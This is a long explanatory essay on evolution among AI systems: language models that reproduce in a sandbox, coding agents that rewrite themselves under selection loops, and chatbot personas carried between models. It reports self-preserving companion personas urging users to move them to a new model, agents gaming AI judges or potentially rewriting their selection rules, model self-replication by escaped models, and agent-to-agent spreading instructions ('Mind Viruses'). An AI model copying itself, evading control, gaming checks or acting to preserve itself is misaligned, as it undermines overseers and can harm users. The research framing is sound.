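Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a parent whose copies mutate less leaves more working offspring. Suppose 10% of the offspring of ordinary models inherit a fatal change, and one model in 100 copies itself exactly. All of that model's offspring work, compared with 90% of the offspring of ordinary models. The ratio of its descendants to the rest therefore grows by a factor of about 1.11 each generation, and on average they make up half the population after 44 generations. A mutation that would be useful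 only later doesn't help the ordinary models survive in the meantime.

Once exact copiers have taken over, adaptation stops because selection has no new variation to act on, and only a mutation could bring mutation back. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving every offspring identical to its parent a fitness of zero. All 80 populations he ran under this rule died out.

Organisms face the same pressure but never reach perfect copying. Greater accuracy takes more energy and time, and when errors are already rare, the benefit of removing a few more is too small for selection to overcome chance. Computers don't have this minimum error rate, because an exact copy of a file is also the simplest to make.

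In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 small networks for 6,000 generations. Each network inherited a string of 100 zeros and ones, which a separate, unchanging network translated into its design. Each new network then trained from scratch on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and copying such strings. Its accuracy on the digits determined how many offspring it had, and its errors in copying its own string were passed on to them as mutations.

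Errors per copy fell 175-fold, to 0.04. The two researchers think the rate might have fallen further with more time or longer strings. But copying competed with digit recognition for the same training and network, so better copying could mean fewer offspring. In one mutant, part of the network switched from copying to recognising digits. Its accuracy rose from 93% to 96%, but it made about 5.5 errors per copy and only 6% of its offspring survived. One survivor had mutations that happened to reverse the switch.

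Hintze's weight-copying models paid no such price, because the two extra characters improved their copying without making them worse at the game.

### Teaching a child what the parent knows

The models described so far had learned little except their own text. Hintze also tried to make a real language model reproduce, using Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest Alibaba has released. Alibaba trained the base version on about 36 trillion tokens, far too many for the model to write out for its offspring. Instead, the inherited text instructs the computer to collect samples of the parent's writing and train a new network on them. The new network has the parent's design but starts from random weights.

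The child is distilled from the parent, learning to match its next-token probabilities, and at regular intervals it also trains on the inherited text itself. The parent was too small to write such a text without further training, so the researcher first fine-tuned it to do so. He then trained children on between 25 million and 2 billion tokens.

The largest child copied the text well. Of its 16 offspring texts, 11 were exact copies and 13 worked when run in the sandbox. But the child had learned much less of its parent's knowledge.

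| Test | Parent | Child after 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming tasks, share of attempts that passed | 81% | 39% |
| Medium programming tasks | 64% | 14% |
| Hard programming tasks | 34% | 0% |

On seven standard benchmarks, the child recovered 36% of its parent's margin over chance. For example, if guessing scored 25% on a test and the parent scored 75%, a child that recovered 36% of the 50-point margin would score 43%. The curve that best fits the results levels off at about 41% of the margin with more training, although a straight line fits almost as well. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, as in model collapse.

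He trained one grandchild, from a text written by a child that had been trained on 800 million tokens. The grandchild was trained on only 100 million tokens and had no working offspring. The original parent's children had none either when trained that little, so the failure doesn't show that each generation was worse than the last. But this model has not yet founded a line of descent.

Training a child on 2 billion tokens takes about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre chip, and costs $100 to $200. On a high-end consumer graphics card, it takes three days. Training on 10 billion tokens takes 10 to 16 days, and training 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years.

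### Does the sandbox do the reproducing?

A sceptic can object that the models reproduce no more than a page in a photocopier does, because the sandbox runs the program, prompts the model and starts each new generation. Hintze gives the usual reply that no organism builds itself unaided. He adds that the sandbox is equivalent to physics and chemistry, because it treats every text the same way and doesn't determine what an offspring will be. In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, an outside program copies and alters the candidates, as when planners use one to improve bus schedules.

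The reply is convincing about copying. In some of the grid worlds that Sayama and Nehaniv review, the rules duplicate any pattern, so the pattern contributes nothing to its own copying. In the sandbox, by contrast, a random text would leave no offspring, and even one wrong character in the program is usually fatal. This is scaffolded reproduction, much more like a virus reproducing than a page being photocopied.

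*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) offers a stricter test of self-reproduction, designed for grid worlds. To pass, a thing must have a code and a machine. Its offspring must inherit changes to the code but not to the machine, because they build their own machines from the code. Removing the machine must also stop the copying.

The models that inherit weights seem to pass the test. Their offspring inherit changes to the weights but not changes to the text, which is also needed for copying. The test is harder to apply when the text is inherited. The trained model is then the machine, but it also stores the text, so damage to its weights can change what its offspring inherit.

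Hintze's reply is less convincing about selection. He writes that the box never inspects what a model inherits, but in the block game the box read the 64 letters and chose the parent by score. There, the box selected parents as a breeder would, although the models still did the copying and produced the variation. Only the population with a fixed computing budget improved without an external score.

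Von Neumann warned that if the ready-made parts supplied to a machine are too large and do too much, the problem of self-reproduction disappears as soon as one defines them. His own detailed design, with its tape, would have filled about 200,000 squares of a simple grid, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines. The text in the sandbox is only 1,791 characters long, largely because existing software supplies the methods for building and training a network.

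Other researchers have supplied much less of the machinery for reproduction. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled 32 grids with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long. The system joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again. It had no separate copying step, so a program could spread only if its own instructions happened to write it over its partner. Programs that passed an arithmetic test got more chances to be paired with others.

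Self-copying programs arose from this random start. The first kind used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as it spread. It was later replaced by a more compact kind, which used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory and so had room left for arithmetic. When Cicala and colleagues removed that instruction and some related ones, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time.

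These results partly answer a question Hintze leaves open, how a replicator could arise without a designer, though for far simpler programs than language models. They also show that having to copy itself can handicap a program. In a version with built-in copying, programs solved more of the harder tasks because they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. No program could switch mutation off, because the system itself kept changing bytes at random.

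### What follows for large models

A large model with access to its own files can copy its weights exactly and with little compute. Because the copies are identical, a line of them would not evolve, though one model's copies might still displace another's. Teaching a child model produces variation, but the smallest model that wrote a working text for Hintze has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. If training time and cost rise in proportion to size, a child that large trained on 2 billion tokens would need about three months of H200 time and cost $4,500 to $9,000.

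A company could easily pay that, so the price mainly limits amateurs and models that have escaped their developer's control. The greater obstacle is that the child would probably be much weaker than its parent, and a larger network would need more than 2 billion tokens to learn well. Hintze sees a nearer danger in tiny replicators, which are cheap enough to evolve now. Someone could select them for exploiting a security weakness instead of for catching blocks.

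Hintze also proposes a method he hasn't tested, in which a model would copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on a collection of text. The offspring would inherit this collection and alter it in turn. It would start with all of its parent's abilities, and each generation would require only a file copy and one fine-tuning run. Related work includes *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a program that merges and mutates the weights of models in populations of up to 40. But Hintze knows of no system in which models inherit and mutate such a collection of text and undergo selection on it.

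He calls this possibility Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution, because offspring would inherit what their parents had acquired. That contrast seems too sharp, since selection doesn't require random variation. If models with better collections left more offspring, selection would act alongside learning, as it can among agents forked with their memory.

Such a line could also stop changing, because a model that no longer altered its collection would avoid every harmful alteration, just as the 12 populations avoided harmful mutations. But a capable model might choose its additions well enough that most helped, and then models that kept changing would leave more offspring than those that had stopped.

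## Coding agents that rewrite themselves, and selection of their lines of descent

Each new generation in Hintze's experiments needed its own set of weights. A coding agent can instead keep the same weights and rewrite only the program around the model, which supplies the model's tools and its instructions for approaching a task. Several research groups have let agents rewrite themselves this way over many generations, while an outer program, the loop, chose which agents would produce new versions. The groups used different selection rules, so the experiments show what happens when the unit of selection changes.

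### An archive of edited agents

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described, in *Goedel Machines*, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for a program that relies on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. They started with one agent that could run commands and edit files, and produced 80 more, each through the same five steps:

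1. The loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. The loop adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

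A child agent that can't edit code can't produce children of its own. The loop does not require a child to score higher than its parent, and the best agent's line of descent included two children that scored lower than their parents.

The loop picks parents at random, giving each agent a weight of s/(1 + n), where n is the number of working children it already has. The value of s rises with the agent's score, from 0.05 at 20% to 0.27 at 40% and 0.5 at 50%. A childless agent that solves 40% of its tasks is therefore slightly more likely to be picked than an agent that solves 50% and has one child, whose weight is 0.25. Only an agent with a perfect score has no chance of being picked.

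The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The original agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14% of the Polyglot tasks. The table compares the best agents from the full method and from three altered versions.

| Version | Who can be a parent | Who edits the code | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
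|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Any agent in the archive | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Only the top scorer | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | Any agent in the archive | The original agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Only the latest working agent | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain its lead there. The winners' scores are somewhat inflated, because the loop chose them on the same tasks. On all of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

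### Parents that a loop breeds

The agent's code is the replicator, although every copy differs from its parent by an edit. The interactor is the running agent, which consists of the code and the model. The model supplies the variation by writing the edits, but it is more like a shared environment than something inherited, because every agent in a run has the same models available.

The code's advantage depends on that environment more in some cases than in others. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved program solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the agents had evolved with o3-mini, the evolved program was only about one point better than the original when both ran on a Claude model.

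In the version without self-improvement, the original agent edited every parent's code. The best result was about 10 points lower on both benchmarks, and the proportion of children that could still edit code fell from 51.3% to 32.5% on SWE-bench. The parent's abilities therefore affect how good its children are and how many of them can reproduce. The agent still needs the loop to start each edit and supply the models, so this is scaffolded reproduction.

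The agents are also under artificial selection, since the loop decides which of them reproduce. They still produce their own offspring, just as cows do when a farmer chooses the bull. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents. If they could, an agent might gain descendants by changing the rules in its own favour without getting better at programming.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extended the method to tasks such as grading mathematics, where being good at the task doesn't make an agent good at editing code. Each program contains both the part that does the task and the part that edits the program, so its children inherit improvements to either. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the agents still didn't control selection or testing in the main experiments.

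### Rating an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argued that a coding agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They instead rated each agent by its clade (the agent and all its descendants), a term they took from the biologist Julian Huxley. Dairy farmers use similar reasoning when they judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

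They define a clade's value as the expected score of the best agent it will contain when the search ends. They prove that a loop with access to this value could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's machine, under simplifying assumptions such as proofs that use no resources. A real loop has to estimate the value, and theirs does so by dividing the total number of tests the clade's members have passed by the total number they have taken.

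Suppose an original agent has two children, A and B, and each of them has two children. Every agent has taken ten tests.

| Agent | Parent | Own score | Tests passed by its clade | Clade measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 40% | 33 of 70 | 47% |
| A | Original | 70% | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| A1 | A | 30% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| A2 | A | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| B | Original | 50% | 17 of 30 | 57% |
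| B1 | B | 60% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| B2 | B | 60% | 6 of 10 | 60% |

A is the best agent, so a greedy loop would edit it again. But A's children are much worse than A, and its clade passed only 12 tests, against 17 for B's. By the clade measure, B and both its children rank above A, so the search moves to their side of the tree. The Darwin machine would probably not choose A either, but only because it divides A's weight by three for having two children. It would do the same if both children had scored 90%.

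The Huxley machine selects a parent by drawing a random number for each agent and taking the agent with the highest. The number tends to be close to the agent's clade measure but varies more where there have been fewer tests, so the agent with the highest clade measure isn't always selected. B1 has taken ten tests and B's clade thirty, so B1's number varies more than B's. The loop separately selects which agents to test, one task at a time, and more often picks those with good scores of their own. The best members of a clade therefore take more tests and count for more in its total.

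Wang and colleagues checked the measure against the best score that any of an agent's descendants reached, leaving out test results that would have revealed the answer. On SWE-bench the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the agent's own score, which the Darwin machine uses. These correlations are weighted toward agents with more tests behind them. When every agent counted equally, they were 0.51 and 0.41, a much smaller difference.

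In a direct comparison, both machines started from the same agent and could run 800 tests.

| | Start | Darwin machine | Huxley machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Processor time | – | 1,231 hours | 517 hours |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor time | – | 2,385 hours | 347 hours |

The lead on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. The saving in time is far larger, but not all of it comes from rating clades. The Huxley machine also stops testing agents that do badly, and it starts new work whenever a processor is free. Separating these effects would require a version that changes only the rule for choosing parents, and nobody has yet reported one.

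The clade is the unit that the loop evaluates when it allots chances to reproduce, much as a farmer judges a bull's daughters and then breeds from the bull. The individual agent is still the unit of selection in other senses. Agents take the tests individually, the loop copies the code of one agent at a time, and it picks the final winner by that agent's own results. Selection among whole species, which biologists also discuss in terms of clades, is a separate matter.

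### When the judges change too

The loops described so far use fixed tests. Work such as writing scientific papers has no such test, and if another AI model judges it, the agents may learn to satisfy that judge without getting better at the work. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the judges evolve as well. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

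The search runs in periods, and in each period one judge scores all the agents. At the end of the period, the loop compares that judge with newly evolved ones on a fixed set of examples, such as papers that people have already accepted or rejected. If a new judge does better, it replaces the old one, and the loop erases the old judge's scores. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) says that these examples keep the system tied to reliable checks.

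When Iacob and colleagues kept one reviewer throughout, the paper-writing agent ended with all 75 of its papers accepted. Selection could then no longer favor better writers, because they couldn't score higher. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the best writer evolved under changing reviewers, against 21.8% for a writer evolved under a fixed one. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen run that produced the first writer, but the other three also preferred that writer.

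The evidence from programming is harder to interpret. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the Red Queen machine's best coder passed 82.1% of the 28 tasks held back for the final test, and a version of the Huxley machine passed 75.0%, so the difference is again two tasks. Better reviewing can hardly have contributed much to this result, because the loop produced the winning coder before it found a strict reviewer. Until the last replacement, every reviewer accepted more than 80% of the faulty code it saw. The final reviewer accepted only 21%, but it also rejected most of the correct code.

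The agents' changes to their code suggest another explanation. Each program in the archive contains a coder, a reviewer and an editing agent, and a child inherits all three. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected both the coder and the reviewer, or code that they share. An edit that improved how the reviewer reads files, for example, could also have helped the coder.

This also means that the coders and reviewers evolve more like peafowl than like foxes and rabbits. In peafowl, the males' tails and the females' taste in tails evolve within one species, and every chick inherits genes for both, whereas foxes and rabbits are separate populations. The influence also runs mostly from reviewers to coders and writers, because coders and writers succeed by getting the current reviewer's approval, while a reviewer is chosen for its agreement with fixed examples.

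The exception is an extra test the researchers used for papers and for DeepSWE. When a new reviewer took over, the loop collected the AI-written work that the old one had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting it. The writers' success with one reviewer therefore affected how later reviewers were selected, which is much closer to what Van Valen had in mind. In the paper experiment, this produced a reviewer that accepted human and AI papers at similar rates, but its accuracy on the human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

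### What the designer can and can't choose

Later systems have changed where the edits come from. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clade measure but lets an agent study how a member of another line handled the same task. The agent then writes its own version of whatever worked. No code passes between the lines, and each agent still has one parent in the family tree. On 60 Polyglot tasks, this method raised an agent's score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley machine reached 77.9% with the same number of tests and edits.

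Without the comparison between lines, the score was 74.6%, lower than the Huxley machine's, even though this version could do everything the Huxley machine does and had one additional kind of edit. So single runs probably vary by several points, but a gap of 15 points or more is harder to attribute to chance.

In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), agents receive a forecast of what an edit will do. In a typical run, the share of new agents that solved at least four of ten preliminary tasks rose from 5% to 45%. As edits get better, selection explains less of the improvement, and in some cases it may not be needed at all. Xie cites a comparison in which evolving an agent's program did not consistently beat letting a model use the same budget for more computation on each task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes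 get better at making them, but that no study has established that improvement reliably accelerates.

In nature, the level at which selection acts depends on which things happen to vary and reproduce, but a designer of these experiments can change that level from the best agent to the whole archive, or from agents to clades, by rewriting a few lines of the loop. Rainey's colleagues could also choose the level when they selected wells of bacteria by colour. The clearest measured effect of such a change is in the Darwin machine's own comparisons, where letting any archived agent become a parent, instead of only the top scorer, added 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

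However, the designer can't make the chosen unit heritable. Rating clades helps only if some lines keep producing better agents than others. If A's next child were as likely to be good as B's, picking parents at random would work just as well. Borrowing between lines may even out these differences in the long run, because a line that can copy the best methods of other lines is less likely to stay behind them.

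## Personas carried from one model to another

Chatbot users mostly notice the persona, the stable character the chatbot displays. A short text can be enough to create one. Suppose the library's system prompt describes a dry, patient librarian called Edith. When the technicians switch from Gemma to a rival model, they paste in the same prompt, and readers still talk to a librarian called Edith. No weights carry over, and the new Edith may be chattier than the old one.

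People, and occasionally other agents, decide which personas to copy, rather than an outer program. Their reasons are much harder to observe than a test score.

### Seeds and spores

In spring 2025, many people began posting on Reddit that their ChatGPT had "awakened". Adele Lopez described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. She called the characters spiral personas because the chatbots kept writing about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, often with alchemical symbols.

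Users shared two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this type in anybody's chat. A "spore" is a fuller record of a particular persona, which a user can load into a new chat or another company's model to bring that persona back. Often the chatbot had suggested the move to another model. Some users also set up forums and websites to spread both seeds and spores.

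Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a few after that, and then a sharp increase at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. Nearly every case originated with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. When she tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced a persona of this kind.

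She was looking for the pattern, so her collection can't show how common it was or how many people tried a seed and got nothing. She found few full transcripts, so it is usually unclear how a persona began. She judged the seed trials herself and reported no comparison chats without a seed. A prompt that describes a mystical being will tend to produce one for the same reason that the library's prompt produces Edith, so a working seed is only weak evidence of contagion.

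### Companions rebuilt after GPT-4o

Other users had come to treat a GPT-4o persona as a friend or partner. OpenAI replaced the model as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 but soon restored it for paying users after a backlash, described in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI retired the model on 13 February 2026. UNB's *Rae fell in love with chatbot Barry* reports that a Michigan business owner said goodbye to her companion. Other users tried to move their companions to another model.

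Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments. Several interviewees had moved a companion from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer, usually by copying its memory logs and custom instructions. One reported that the companion said all the same things on Grok, "maybe a little less poetic". One user in the posts studied for *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) had only "partially" reincarnated a companion on Gemini. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* describes someone who moved a companion to Claude and had to connect a separate voice generator to restore its voice.

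Many users thought a persona could not be moved to another model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found few stories of migration among the protests and quoted a user who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reported mixed success even when users moved to GPT-5, a model from the same company.

The users' own verdicts are hard to rely on, because someone who has spent weeks rebuilding a companion wants to recognise it and will keep correcting it until they do. In a fairer test, strangers would try to match unlabelled replies from the old companion with replies from several rebuilt ones, also unlabelled.

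### Persona files that agents can rewrite

The agent platform OpenClaw stores an agent's persona in its own file, SOUL.md. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), this file sets the agent's tone and the limits of its behaviour, while a separate file holds its name. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) notes that the default version includes principles such as "have opinions". An owner can copy SOUL.md to another agent, or keep it and change the model. Unlike a fork that includes the original agent's memory, an agent that receives only a copy of SOUL.md inherits a character but no record of past work.

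People also adapt the file. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) prints a version modelled on OpenClaw's that gives the agent curiosity, a low tolerance for boredom and permission to swear. Such copying is generally hard to trace because the files stay on their owners' machines. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that nobody can read another agent's persona file even on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents that opened in January 2026.

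Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used a simulation to measure how texts spread between agents. One agent started with a text that included instructions to pass it on, and exchanged messages with a second agent. The software then wiped their conversation and kept only their files. If the second agent adopted the text, it went on to meet a fresh agent, and so on for up to ten handovers. Some texts promoted a belief, such as a love of whales, and others ordered an action.

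Of the agents that adopted a text of the second kind, 88% put it in their persona file and passed it on in 55% of their meetings. The other 12% stored it elsewhere and passed it on in 17% of theirs. Overall, agents passed the text on in about half of their meetings, so such a text would spread through a population in which each agent met more than two others.

The beliefs often changed as they spread. When agents paraphrased the texts, one about the rights of AI systems lost all mention of rights and kept only a vague "chain of minds". Another, about American dominance, was reduced to the claim that the agents depended on the type of computer they ran on. Both kept spreading. Texts that agents copied word for word kept their content much better.

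These conditions favoured spread because most of the agents had nothing else to do. A short warning in the persona file made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a small imitation of Moltbook, where their method failed to produce a text that spread well through messages alone. On the real site, they found several attempts, but none was very successful.

### Is the character inherited, or only the text?

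The same cycle runs through all three cases, with different parts.

| | Spiral personas | Rebuilt companions | Persona files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Seed or spore | Custom instructions and memory logs | SOUL.md |
| Model that reads it | GPT-4o at first, later others | Whichever model the user moves to | Whichever model the owner selects |
| Resulting behaviour | Mystical talk about self-awareness | A familiar partner's manner | The agent's tone and limits |
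| Who passes it on | A user who posts it for strangers | The user, for private use | An owner, or an agent that messages another |

The text fits Hull's definition of a replicator. The interactor is the character that people meet, which needs both the text and a model to run it. Users keep a companion or repost a seed because of how the character behaves, but they copy only the text, and each model produces the character anew from it.

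How well a persona carries over to another model depends on how far the text determines the character. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients from written descriptions and answered a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate runs. For five of the models, the scores typically varied by only 2% to 4% from run to run. Without a description, answers varied between models across nearly the whole scale. The same text therefore gives steady results within one model, but to produce the same character in another model, it has to override large differences between the models.

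The model's own habits also return as a conversation goes on. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three models sarcastic and cold personas. Over long conversations the personas became less sarcastic and less cold, and each model moved towards its own default. Default personas can also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found that some drifted from their usual assistant manner almost at once, while one hardly changed. Most of the users Lee and colleagues interviewed repeated agreed "anchor words" to their companions, which reinforces the inherited text against this drift.

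Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, compares the underlying pattern of information to a virus and the persona to a symptom. On this view, a kind and sincere persona can come from a text that spreads aggressively, so the persona's apparent intentions are a poor guide to what the text will do. The model is like the infected cell, since it supplies the machinery that turns the text into behaviour, but any harm falls on the user, so the role of host is split between them. The user is also a carrier, like a mosquito, but unlike a mosquito can edit the text and choose to spread it.

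Another comparison is with Dawkins's memes, which are ideas, tunes and habits that pass from person to person by imitation. A user who reads about spirals and later brings them up with a chatbot is passing on a meme. A spore is a more exact replicator than most memes, because pasting preserves every character, whereas a retold idea tends to change, as it did between the simulated agents.

### Likeness without descent

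Two spiral personas may resemble each other even if no text has passed between them. Models learn from much the same writing and go through similar further training, so a slight push might bring out the same character in many chats independently. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, partly because users were upset to find that strangers had the same "insights". She leaves open whether the personas' use of the word "ache" for their lack of continuity has spread or keeps reappearing independently.

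In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had pairs of identical models talk to each other for 60 messages. The models were given no task and no seed, and each conversation opened with "Hello!" Four of the seven models, from four different companies, settled into the meditative, symbolic talk that researchers call the "spiritual bliss" state, and the other three mostly did not. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave closely matching reports of inner experience in response to simple prompts about their own processing.

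*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests how ordinary users could get the same result. Three open-weight models moved away from their default persona in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the philosophy of AI. Many users of spiral personas were having these kinds of conversation.

A result from Papadopoulos and colleagues also supports independent origin. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of texts that had survived many rounds of selection for spreading, but also in 96% of texts that a model had just written for the same purpose, before any selection. The model's habits therefore explain most of the likeness, but the themes also had some effect on spreading, since removing the whole set of mystical and science-fiction themes made the texts spread somewhat less well on average.

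Behavior that agents pick up from a shared source can also look like contagion between them. OpenClaw agents that join Moltbook fetch an instruction file from its server every 30 minutes and follow it, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). If thousands of them become chatty on the same afternoon, they may all have read the same new file.

Both explanations can be true. Douglas thinks prions may be an even better comparison than viruses, because a prion can arise spontaneously before it spreads. Spiral personas might have appeared independently in thousands of chats, and users might then have spread a few of them with seeds.

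To tell descent from independent origin, researchers need traits that two models would be unlikely to develop independently, which rules out talk of consciousness. Scholars use shared mistakes to work out which medieval manuscript was copied from which, and the same method could work here. Suppose the library's prompt gives Edith a one-eyed cat called Folio. If an assistant in another town mentions Folio, somebody has almost certainly copied the prompt or Edith's replies.

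The alchemical symbols are weaker evidence, since two models trained on the same occult books might both produce them. Researchers could check this by giving models trained before 2025 vague spiritual prompts without seeds. They could also put a harmless invented detail into some seeds and see where it turned up. The persona file in *Is this machine playing?* may contain a natural example of a traceable detail. One line is an instruction for the agent to update its files, but the last line forbids it to change the persona file. The contradiction probably came from adapting a text written for agents that could edit their own persona.

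### Sydney in later models

A persona can also pass to a later model through training data that includes transcripts of it. The best-documented case is Sydney, which appeared in Microsoft's Bing search in early 2023 and became famous for its emotional and unsettling conversations. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, but people had already copied the transcripts into news stories, blogs and social media, and those copies ended up in the training data of later models.

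For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) collected 4,536 animal fables from models made by five companies. Each model wrote some with no system prompt, some with the original Bing prompt and some with only the words "You are Sydney". Those three words can evoke the character in newer models because they learned about it in training. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half the requests under the restrictive original prompt but played Sydney freely under the short one.

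The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because Microsoft had chosen a poor method for picking each next word. Milička and Bednářová found the same repetition in fables that newer models wrote as Sydney, although those models have no such fault. In one fable, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, two characters confess their weaknesses in matching strings of short sentences. The repetition looks like an inherited error, the kind that distinguishes descent from coincidence.

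The two researchers give an example of repetition but don't measure how often each persona repeats itself. Repetition is common in fables, so a count would make the evidence stronger. Their collection includes fables by the same models with no persona, so somebody could compare how often the models repeat themselves with and without one.

In this case the replicators are the transcripts and everything people wrote about Sydney, and the later character may owe as much to the commentary as to the original. Unlike in subliminal learning, where a preference passes through text that has no visible connection with it, the transcripts show Sydney's character openly. This route is slow because each step takes a new training run, while a seed can reach a new chat in minutes. Some users of spiral personas have tried to use the route deliberately. Lopez found long manifestos whose stated purpose was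 to get into the training data of the next models.

### Are spiral personas parasites?

Lopez calls a spiral persona a parasite only when it harms its user, and she believes most of them do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. A reader objected that she had said little about what the users believed. The reader argued that if users think they are helping a conscious being in distress, they are posting its messages out of misguided kindness, and that parasites don't usually have willing hosts. The reader compared her approach to a study of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians think it is true.

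She answered that willingness doesn't matter, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy to spread it. She had left out individual delusions to protect the people concerned. Her answer about willingness is reasonable as a definition of parasitism, but the reader is right about explanation, because nobody can predict which seeds will spread without knowing why people pass them on.

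Showing that selection favours parasitic personas requires evidence that they spread because of what they do to users and that they leave those users worse off. Suppose 100 people try seed A and five repost it, while 100 similar people try seed B and 20 repost it. Seed B's persona tells users they have been chosen. If researchers remove that flattery and reposting falls to five, then B was spreading because of its effect on users. If those users also end up worse off than people who tried neither seed, it is fair to call the persona a parasite. A larger number of copies online is weaker evidence, because B may have more copies only because the moderator of a large forum pinned it.

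Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a test of this kind on agents by stripping the mystical themes from their texts, but Lopez's evidence includes nothing similar for people. The closest human evidence comes from the rebuilt companions. Many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed recalled that their companion had urged the move to a new platform, sometimes expressing panic or fear of disappearing, and the researchers think this probably motivated them. If so, the companion's behaviour helped to get its own text copied. But the interviews don't show whether people whose companions stayed calm were less likely to move them.

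Douglas proposed testing the idea over time by checking whether personas that spread by different routes develop into separate strains, as he expected. A persona that depends on a long private relationship should evolve to do its user little harm, because it needs the user to keep coming back. One that spreads through public posts can do more harm and still spread, and one that spreads through training data needs a person only long enough to upload the text. He wrote that if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection.

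One of his readers replied that new cases had stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone, and concluded that the cause was that model's training rather than a character that could move between models. If so, there may be too few cases left to form distinct strains. About half of the seeds Lopez tried on GPT-5 still produced a persona, but the seeds may have lost the supply of new users whom GPT-4o had won over without any seed.

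## Model families as units of selection

A model family is a series of models that one company releases under one name, often in several sizes and over several generations. A developer who replaces Qwen3 with Qwen3.5, for example, changes models but stays within the Qwen family. Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama are open-weight families, while Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. People describe these families as rivals that rise and die out, much as palaeontologists describe groups of species. Biologists have long argued over whether selection can act on a species as such or only on the organisms in it, and the same question applies to a model family and the models in it.

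### Qwen overtakes Llama

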